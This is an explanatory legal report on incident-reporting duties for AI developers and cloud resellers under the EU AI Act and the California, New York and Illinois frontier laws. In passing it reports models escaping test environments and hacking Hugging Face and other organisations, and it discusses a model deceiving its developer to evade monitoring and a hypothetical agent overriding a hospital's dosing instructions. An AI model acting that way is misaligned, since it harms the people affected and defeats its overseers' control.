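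A reseller that builds the model into its own AI system becomes the provider of that system. If Microsoft sells an office assistant that uses an OpenAI model, Microsoft has the duties for the assistant and OpenAI keeps those for the model. An ordinary office assistant is not a high-risk system, so Microsoft would have no duty under the Act to report serious incidents. OpenAI would still have to report them if its model was involved, but it might depend on Microsoft to learn what happened.

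The Act requires information to pass more reliably from the developer to downstream providers than the other way. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must give documentation to companies that want to build its model into their systems, so that they can understand its abilities and limits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation includes the model's acceptable-use policies. Downstream providers can also complain to the AI Office if they think the developer has broken the Act. Neither rule requires downstream providers to warn the developer about misuse.

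### Users of high-risk systems must tell the provider

The Act does impose such a duty for high-risk AI systems, like software that screens job applicants. A company that uses one in its work is a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the national authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. A deployer that controls the system's logs must also keep them for at least six months, whereas cloud companies store Fable traffic for 30 days.

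The provider then reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives the provider at most 15 days, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The national authority must immediately tell the Commission, so the AI Office should learn of the incident even if the model's developer doesn't know about it.

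For most incidents, the reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This might mean that a provider has less time to report if its customer is slow to tell it about the incident, or the deployer's awareness might count only when the deployer has to make the report itself. Under the Code, however, a reseller's awareness does not start the reporting period for the model's developer.

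These duties are not yet fully in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists 2 August 2026 as the reporting article's start date, but the article has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

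The Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* noted that the draft did not cover the separate duty for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and advised companies subject to both duties to align their procedures where possible.

A general chatbot does not become a high-risk system because a criminal uses it, so even the postponed rules would not apply to the hospital case. If they did, the deployer required to report the incident would be the extortionist. The reporting duty is much more useful when the deployer is honest. For example, a hiring company that noticed its software was rejecting every applicant over 50 would have to tell the provider immediately.

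### No similar duty for a company that only hosts a model

AWS does not become a deployer by hosting Claude for a customer. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, which describes the customer better than it describes AWS. AWS resembles a distributor in that it makes another company's product available, but the Act defines distributors as companies that supply AI systems, and Claude by itself is a model. The Act has no separate category for companies that distribute general-purpose AI models.

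If a cloud company added a chat window to a model, an authority might treat the combination as an AI system and the company as its provider or distributor. That would not create a duty to report serious incidents unless the system was high-risk. The company could try to avoid the uncertainty by offering only access to the model.

| What the reseller does | Provider of the model | Reseller's duty to report serious incidents under the Act |
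|---|---|---|
| Hosts the model under the developer's name | Developer | None |
| Modifies it below the compute limit | Developer | None |
| Modifies a systemic-risk model above the limit | Reseller, for the modified version | To the AI Office |
| Has a systemic-risk model developed and sells it as its own | Reseller | To the AI Office |
| Builds the model into an ordinary product | Developer | None |
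| Builds the model into a high-risk product | Developer | To national authorities, once the postponed rules apply |

Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, as have Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This does not seem to fill the gap, because the commitments concern incidents involving the signatory's own models. Google would report on Gemini, but its signature would not clearly oblige it to report anything if the extortionist used Claude on Google Cloud.

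A reseller with no duty to report can still do so voluntarily. Google could write to Anthropic or the AI Office after closing an account, subject to its obligations to the customer. Anthropic could also make such notices a condition of letting Google sell Claude. Anthropic has a reason to ask for them, because it is the company the Commission can fine under the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

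The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, which it spent in technical discussions with developers. Its powers to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so when a customer misuses an older model on a cloud, the model's developer may not yet have to report.

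According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it considers commitments under the Code when it sets the amount.

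Negligence would probably be the main issue if a report never reached the developer. If Anthropic had asked AWS for incident notices and AWS failed to send one, Anthropic could argue that it had done what it reasonably could. That would be harder to argue if it had never asked. These fines apply only to providers of GPAI models, so AWS could not be fined as Claude's host for failing to pass on a report. Liability law determines whether a victim could sue either company.

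The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Anthropic would need AWS's help to do that on Bedrock, as it did when it withdrew Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them, after several hacking incidents involving AI models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

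The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Arab48, it was reviewing replies in October, and the requests did not mean it had found a breach. Accounts of enforcement up to mid-October describe requests and inquiries but no fines.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that the European Commission was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Some lawyers argued that the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market.

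If the Commission's view prevails, a developer may have to report incidents even before its model goes on sale. This would extend the developer's duties but not a reseller's. The investigation also concerns models' behavior in the developers' own tests, which involved no cloud customers.

The questions about monitoring after release are more relevant to resellers. To answer them fully, Anthropic would have to explain how it monitors Claude on Bedrock, where it cannot see the prompts. The Commission has not said publicly whether it asked about resellers or what any developer told it.

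## Who must report under the California, New York and Illinois frontier-model laws?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to tell the state about the worst incidents involving the most capable AI models. As under the EU's AI Act, the duty falls on the company that trained the model. But the state laws cover far fewer incidents, and a cloud company that only resells a model does not have to tell the state or the developer what it finds.

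California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws copy most of its definitions and take effect a year later.

SB 53 regulates only developers, while an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have put duties on companies that run large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group to propose another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

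### Who counts as a frontier developer?

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, has general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

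A frontier developer is a person, in practice a company, that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework, and only they can be fined.

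Anthropic and OpenAI are probably both large frontier developers. When the Illinois Senate Democrats announced their state's law, they described its targets as companies developing models "such as ChatGPT and Claude". Many of the smaller models on Bedrock would fall below the threshold. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving those models.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic therefore deploys Claude when it provides the model to AWS to sell, and harm that a Bedrock customer causes can still result from Anthropic's deployment.

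AWS also deploys Claude, under the plain meaning of the definition, when it lets a bank use the model. But SB 53 imposes no duty for deployment alone. Its reporting rule applies to "a frontier developer", and AWS did not train Claude.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's almost identical definition the same way. Its *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, deploy, license or host other companies' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers.

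A reseller that trains a model further is harder to classify. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and a reseller used another 2 × 10²⁵ to make a medical version. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning together, so the medical version, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, seems to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person "has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10²⁶ operations. If the law is read literally, nobody would have to report an incident involving this model. The wording does leave room for California to argue that the reseller should count the original run as its own. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, the first developer would clearly remain responsible, because the reseller added less than a third of the original computing power.

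### What California counts as a critical safety incident

Most of the reporting duty depends on the definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

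- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by the model in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss.

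A critical safety incident is then any one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

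A cloud company could easily notice stolen weights before the developer does. AWS, for example, might discover that someone had copied Claude from Bedrock long before Anthropic did. Under SB 53, the theft would become a critical safety incident only if someone was then hurt. The law's whistleblower protections for employees use a broader definition that includes property damage, but that definition doesn't change what the company must report.

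Most misuse by customers could qualify only as the second event. A customer who tricks Claude into helping with a crime usually still controls it, since Claude is doing what the customer wants. Loss of control better describes an AI agent that ignores a hospital's instructions and changes the dose on an infusion pump. One injured patient would be enough for that to qualify. But SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so the developer has to decide whether an incident was a loss of control or an ordinary software fault.

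The fourth event requires no injury, but it is hard to apply to resold models. It covers deception "against the frontier developer", and AWS does the monitoring on Bedrock. If Claude misled AWS's reviewers about what it was doing for a customer, Anthropic could say that Claude had deceived AWS, not Anthropic. A regulator might answer that AWS reviews Fable traffic because Anthropic requires it, so the review is partly Anthropic's own monitoring. The regulator's argument would be weaker for a model that AWS monitors only under its own rules.

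### A fraud campaign and a mass-casualty attempt

Suppose a gang uses Claude on Bedrock to write convincing messages to pensioners and steals $5,000 from each of 8,000 people. The total is $40 million, far below the $1 billion SB 53 requires, and 8,000 separate thefts may not count as a "single incident" anyway. The gang also chooses the victims and collects the money, so Claude is acting under human oversight.

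If the gang let an AI agent run the whole fraud unsupervised, the conduct would fit the definition, since theft by false pretences is on the list, but the loss would still be too small. If the gang kept supervising the agent, the fraud would not count even if it took $2 billion.

The same rule excludes the hospital case, because the extortionist makes every decision himself. Anthropic would not have to report the attack to California even if more than 50 patients died. The 2025 espionage campaign comes closer to being reportable, because Claude did most of the hands-on work. But people approved the main steps, which probably counts as meaningful oversight, and no one is known to have been hurt.

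For weapons, by contrast, SB 53 counts a model's expert-level help even when a person directs the whole project. Suppose a man bypasses Fable's safeguards on Bedrock and gets instructions for making a nerve agent. AWS's reviewers read the flagged requests, close his account and call the police, who arrest him before he has made anything.

This is about as serious as misuse can get without anyone being hurt, but it is not a critical safety incident, because the second event requires harm. AWS has no duty to report the case under SB 53, and Anthropic would have none either, even if AWS sent it the whole conversation that afternoon.

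Suppose he does release the nerve agent, killing three people and seriously injuring 20. That is fewer than the required 50 victims, so the catastrophic risk has arguably not materialised. But Anthropic could have foreseen hundreds of deaths from such help, and one could say that the risk materialised on a smaller scale than feared. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, which favours the broader reading, so a cautious developer would report the attack.

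With 60 victims, the scale is clear, but Anthropic still has to establish that Fable gave the man expert-level help, that this help contributed materially, and that he could not have found much the same information in a textbook. All of this depends on what Fable told him, and AWS keeps that text, normally for no more than 30 days.

There are reasons to limit which incidents must be reported. An agency can investigate every report if it receives ten a year, but not if it receives every phishing complaint. The police already deal with fraud. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although a threshold based on computing power does that without exempting foiled attacks from reporting.

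The exclusion of near misses is harder to defend. The law's opening findings describe timely reports as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". A failed nerve-agent attack shows that a model's safeguards can be defeated. If the developer had to report it, officials would learn this without anyone having died, and the developer would only have to file one short form.

### When and how developers report to California

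Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to cover which company was running the model or who first noticed the problem. The developer can send an amended report if it learns more.

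If a critical safety incident could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment, the developer has 24 hours from discovering the danger to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already happened. It would cover a poisoning that was still spreading, but not someone who had a recipe for the poison and had not yet used it.

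Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist or a victim cannot obtain them with a records request. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The law does not list other AI companies as recipients. If Anthropic reported an attack that a customer had carried out through Bedrock, the law would give the state no obvious way to warn Google or Microsoft, where the same person might also have accounts. The state could tell the federal government, which might warn them.

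Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so bad publicity would probably worry it more. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty if they fail to.

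### What if the reseller finds out first?

Suppose the nerve-agent attack happens on 1 March 2027 and seriously injures 60 people. On 4 March, AWS's reviewers find the conversation, realise what it was for and close the account. Anthropic hears nothing until 29 March, when the police call.

AWS has no duty to report the incident under SB 53 or to tell Anthropic about it. Anthropic must report within 15 days of discovering the incident, so its report is due on 13 April, 40 days after AWS understood what had happened. If AWS's knowledge counted as Anthropic's, the report would have been due on 19 March, ten days before Anthropic heard of the attack.

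SB 53 does not define "discovering". The word ordinarily means that somebody at the company has found out, so evidence that nobody has recognised would not be enough. This matters on Google Cloud, where Anthropic's software may scan Fable traffic that no Anthropic employee reads. An automated alert about a single account probably does not count as discovering a mass poisoning, although an employee who ignored the alert for a month would have trouble defending the delay.

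AWS's knowledge could count as Anthropic's if AWS were acting as Anthropic's agent. Under general agency law, courts often treat a company as knowing what its agent learned while doing the work the company gave it. If Anthropic hired a contractor to review flagged conversations, for example, Anthropic would struggle to claim ignorance of what the contractor read, even if the contractor never passed it on.

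AWS's review of Fable traffic is a little like an agent's work for a principal, because Anthropic requires the review and one purpose is to enforce Anthropic's usage policy. But an agent normally works under the principal's control and is free to report to the principal. On Bedrock, AWS controls the review, withholds the text from Anthropic and is also protecting its own service. The unpublished contract between the two companies may also include a clause that neither is the other's agent, as commercial contracts often do.

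So a court would probably not treat AWS's knowledge as Anthropic's. The argument for doing so would be even weaker for Claude Opus 4.8, because AWS neither stores nor reviews that model's Bedrock traffic for Anthropic. Under EFS, the customer's own security team may see an alert first, and that team is clearly not acting as Anthropic's agent when it investigates the customer's staff.

This gives developers an incentive to know less, so that they have less to report. SB 53 weakens that incentive slightly. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and California can fine it for not following its own framework. If Anthropic promised in its framework that resellers would notify it of serious misuse, but never arranged for them to do so, it could be fined. But Anthropic writes the framework and could avoid this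 risk by promising less. The law also prohibits Anthropic from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could not safely claim to watch for misuse everywhere if it sees none of the activity on Bedrock.

AWS could report the attack voluntarily. The Office of Emergency Services must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and nothing in SB 53 suggests that companies are excluded. The office must review developers' reports, but it "may" review those from the public. AWS would also have to consider what it had promised the customer about confidentiality.

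The duty works worst when the developer is far removed from the customer. If one of Alibaba's Qwen models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Alibaba would have to report an incident on Bedrock, even though it does not see the prompts and has little reason to contact a Californian emergency office. California's Attorney General could sue but might have difficulty collecting the penalty.

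### Cloud companies that also train models

Google trains the Gemini models, and Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models. Any of the three that has used more than 10²⁶ operations on one model is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's point about companies that "only" host models would then not apply to it.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", which may or may not include other companies' models that it hosts. Someone could argue that Claude on Google Cloud is one of Google's frontier models, since Google sells it, runs it and bills customers for it.

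The rest of the law, however, suggests that a developer must report only incidents involving models it trained. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident refers to a model deceiving "its frontier developer", which ties the model to the company that trained it. The definition of a frontier developer also depends on training a particular model. Google therefore almost certainly has to report an incident involving Gemini but not one involving Claude.

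As a result, a company may have to report one incident but not a nearly identical one. Suppose Google's reviewers find that two customers got expert help with the same weapon, one from Gemini and the other from Claude, and that each caused mass casualties. Google would have 15 days to report the Gemini case. Even if the same employees had read both conversations and knew how to report them, Google could leave the Claude case to Anthropic, which might not know about it yet.

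If one attacker used both Gemini and Claude, Google's report on Gemini would probably mention Claude, because the report has to describe the incident. Google would not have to send Anthropic a copy.

### New York shortens the deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments, which replaced the original text with one much closer to SB 53, on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

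New York uses California's definitions of a frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the fraud campaign and the foiled nerve-agent attack would not be reportable there either. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It would presumably cover a model on Bedrock that New York customers use, wherever the data centre is.

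The main change is the deadline, which gives a developer 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour emergency rule is the same as California's.

A developer can no longer wait until its investigation is finished. If AWS emailed Anthropic on 4 March to say that a Fable user seemed to be behind the poisoning, Anthropic might not have "discovered" a critical safety incident under California's law, but it would probably have enough evidence for a reasonable belief under New York's, and its New York report would be due on 7 March. If AWS sent nothing and the police called Anthropic on 29 March, that report would be due on 1 April.

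Only facts that the developer has learned start the 72-hour deadline, so facts known only to AWS don't start it for either company unless a court treats AWS as Anthropic's agent. The shorter deadline also makes a reseller's warning more burdensome, since Anthropic would have three days to work out what happened from logs it may not be able to read. This is manageable because the first report can be brief and Anthropic can amend it later.

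Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes New York Governor Hochul's approval memo, which said that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe "limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". The law's final reporting section does not contain this sentence. A developer can presumably still report what it does not know, but the memo dealt with companies that modify a model, not those that host it unchanged.

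The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law does not let victims sue over a missed report. It preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else may be responsible for the harm. Anthropic could make that argument about AWS if AWS had closed an attacker's account without telling anyone. But the provision concerns only responsibility for the harm, and it does not excuse a late report or require AWS to do anything.

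New York requires large frontier developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts with the new office. The penalties for a missing statement apply if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in New York without a current one on file. That wording could cover AWS, which operates Claude, but the penalty is probably aimed at large frontier developers, since only they have to file. Even on the broadest reading, AWS would be liable for a missing statement, not for failing to report an incident.

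New York's law may change more in practice than California's, because the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, SB 53 gives California's agency no such broad power. The New York department could explain when a developer has a reasonable belief about an incident on another company's cloud, or what a developer should ask its resellers for. A rule requiring AWS to report would be much easier to challenge, because the legislature put the duty on developers.

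### Illinois adds audits and protects more employees

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. It has substantially the same core requirements as the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Incident reporting starts on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor start a year later.

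The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The emergency deadline is again 24 hours. Penalties match New York's and apply only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

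Like New York, Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and penalizes "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without one. The penalty is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. There is the same doubt about whether the penalty could apply to a reseller.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Each year, an auditor will check whether a large developer follows its own framework, including its process for identifying critical safety incidents. An auditor could ask Anthropic how it would learn of an incident on Bedrock, and conclude that Anthropic has no reliable way to find out. Anthropic would then have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs from Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot give it AWS's logs, so the audit could show that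 reports are missing from one cloud but not what they would have contained.

The Illinois law also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid any employer from retaliating against an employee who, in good faith, discloses a violation of the new law. This is broader than SB 53's whistleblower rules, which bind only frontier developers. For example, if a reviewer at AWS in Chicago knew that Anthropic had learned of a reportable attack and had not reported it, AWS could not lawfully punish the reviewer for telling the state.

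The protection depends on a violation to disclose. If Anthropic never learned of the attack because AWS did not tell it, neither company has broken the law. The reviewer would have to rely on more general protections, or on a good-faith but mistaken belief that AWS had a duty to report.

### SB 53's first year

It is unclear how many reports California received in 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. This may be the first reliable count, because the reports themselves are exempt from records requests. A low number could mean either that there were few catastrophes, which is likely given the threshold, or that developers did not hear about incidents on other companies' clouds. The summary does not have to separate incidents involving resold access from those involving direct access.

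Penalties should be easier to track than reports because the Attorney General has to go to court to collect them. But a missed report is hard to prove when the only evidence of the incident is in a reseller's logs.

In the summer of 2026, during SB 53's first year, an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, and Claude models broke into three outside organisations. SB 53 was written with this kind of event in mind, but whether OpenAI or Anthropic had to tell California is debatable. No death or injury is known, which seems to rule out "loss of control" under the law. A model deceiving its developer would count even without an injury, but a model can break into another company's systems without deceiving its developer.

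According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California in August to amend the law so that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget called this a surprising reversal because OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024. The bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047, a different bill, so the reversal is less complete than it sounds. OpenAI's proposal would have helped organisations that models broke into during tests. It would not have required anything of resellers or covered customers who misuse a model after its release.

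California was still at the beginning of implementing SB 53 in November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026). The state still had to decide, among other things, which companies to cover and how to sort information about incidents. The report also argues that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One contributor to the report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

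By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who is covered. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. It could point out that the definitions leave out cloud companies that run models, but only the legislature could require those companies to report.

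### Federal challenges to the state laws

A federal law could override, or pre-empt, all three state laws. President Trump has pushed for this. In an executive order on a national policy framework for AI, he told federal agencies to contest state laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". In April 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the California and New York laws potential "prime targets". By then, Trump had also called for pre-empting state AI laws, including those on AI development, in a published policy framework.

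An executive order does not repeal a state law. Developers must keep reporting under SB 53 unless Congress passes a statute that overrides it or a court finds that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

Congress does not seem to have replaced the three state laws with a federal statute by late 2026. In its August post, OpenAI hinted that the states were building the foundation for a national standard because Congress had not offered one. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described the three laws as enacted oversight legislation, and in November Ziosi wrote that the federal government was grappling with similar questions. These sources are reasonable evidence about Congress but weaker evidence about whether any lawsuit against the laws was under way in December.

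California and New York may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, if it is at least roughly as strict. In New York, a developer that does so must send the state copies of its federal reports. In Illinois, the federal requirements must also cover independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These provisions would not block Congress or a federal agency from requiring cloud companies to report, but they would not extend the state duties to those companies either.

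SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Pentagon bought Claude from Anthropic under a contract that forbade Anthropic to disclose incidents, Anthropic would not have to report them to California. If the Pentagon bought Claude through AWS, the contract would be with AWS, which did not train the model. Anthropic would then probably still have to report incidents, though it would be even less likely to hear about them.

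### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What starts the deadline | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief |
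| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests |
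| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Wording that could involve a reseller | Members of the public may report | Members of the public may report; developers may argue that others are responsible for harm; "any person" in the filing penalty | Members of the public may report; any employer's staff may disclose violations; "any person" in the filing penalty |
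| Duty on a company that only hosts the model | None | None | None |
| First official summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

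## What must a cloud company report in its own right?

AWS has no duty to report an incident involving Claude under the EU's AI Act or the three state laws, because Anthropic trained the model. Other laws apply to AWS because it stores and processes customers' data, whoever trained the model. A US law on child sexual abuse and an EU rule on threats to life can require a cloud company to report what a customer is doing. The rest mostly concern failures and break-ins in the company's own systems.

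Privacy laws pull the other way. They restrict what AWS may tell Anthropic about a customer, even when AWS wants to share it.

### Child sexual abuse in US law

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a "provider" to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains actual knowledge of the facts.

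A provider is a company that offers an electronic communication service, such as email, or a remote computing service, which stores or processes data for the public over a network. Bedrock processes customers' text and images on AWS's computers and returns the result, so it seems to be a remote computing service. Claude on Anthropic's own platform probably is too. The company that sees the material therefore has to report it, which avoids the main weakness of the AI laws. That company is AWS on Bedrock, and would usually be Anthropic on Foundry.

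Under the actual knowledge test, a company does not have to report what it should have noticed but did not. The law also does not require a provider to monitor customers or to "search, screen, or scan" for abuse. A cloud company that stored and checked nothing would therefore rarely have anything to report, and it would not be breaking this law.

In May 2024, the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended the reporting duty to cover child sex trafficking and enticing a minor into sexual activity. This matters for models that write text because enticement usually happens in words, whereas child sexual abuse material means images and video. Suppose a man uses Fable on Bedrock to write messages persuading a 13-year-old to meet him for sex. If a classifier flags the requests and an AWS reviewer realises what he is doing,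 AWS must report him. If he uses Claude Opus 4.8 instead, AWS stores none of the text, so its staff would probably never know.

The REPORT Act also extended how long a provider must preserve the contents of a report, from 90 days to a year. A provider may keep them longer to help prevent child exploitation.

Congress raised the maximum fines for a provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report:

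| | Before May 2024 | Since May 2024, fewer than 100 million monthly users | Since May 2024, 100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Later failures | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1 million |

It is unclear how to count Bedrock's users, because its direct customers are mostly organisations, some with millions of users of their own.

The provider largely decides what goes into a report. The report may include the suspect's identity, location and payment details, the time of the upload and the images themselves, but the law does not require the provider to name the AI model. NCMEC may share information with police forces in the US and abroad and, for some purposes, with other providers. For example, it can give providers an image's digital fingerprint so that they can block copies. The fingerprint could help Anthropic recognise an image that AWS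 had reported, but it would not identify the Bedrock customer who had sent the image.

### What Bedrock checks, and what it leaves to customers

AWS uses automated checks to look for apparent child sexual abuse material in the images that customers send to Bedrock or generate with it. If the software finds some, AWS may block the request and return an error. It may also store and review the image, solely to decide whether it is abuse material, and may report it to NCMEC or another authority. AWS does not limit this policy to particular models, so the policy seems to allow storing these images even for models whose traffic AWS otherwise never stores.

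AWS says it "may" report, but under the law a provider "shall" report. The most likely explanation is that a flag from a classifier does not yet amount to actual knowledge. Once an employee has looked at the image and recognised it, AWS must report it. It is less clear whether AWS must report an image that the software blocks and nobody looks at. AWS could argue that it knew only that a program had given the image a high score, but that would be less convincing if the image matched one that investigators had already identified.

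AWS also warns customers that the law may require them to do more, and that complying is their responsibility. Suppose a company runs a photo-editing app on Bedrock and one of its users uploads an abuse image. AWS can see the image and the company's account, but may not know who the user is. The company knows the user, but Bedrock sends it a "ValidationException", an error that a programmer might attribute to a badly formatted request. If the company investigates and finds the image, it may have to report to NCMEC as a provider itself. The police could need both reports, because one contains the image and the other identifies the suspect.

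### Threats to life under EU law

The EU rule covers a much wider range of crimes. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires a hosting provider to "promptly inform" the police or judicial authorities in the member state concerned when it learns of anything that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. According to Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, this duty has applied to hosting providers of every size since 17 February 2024.

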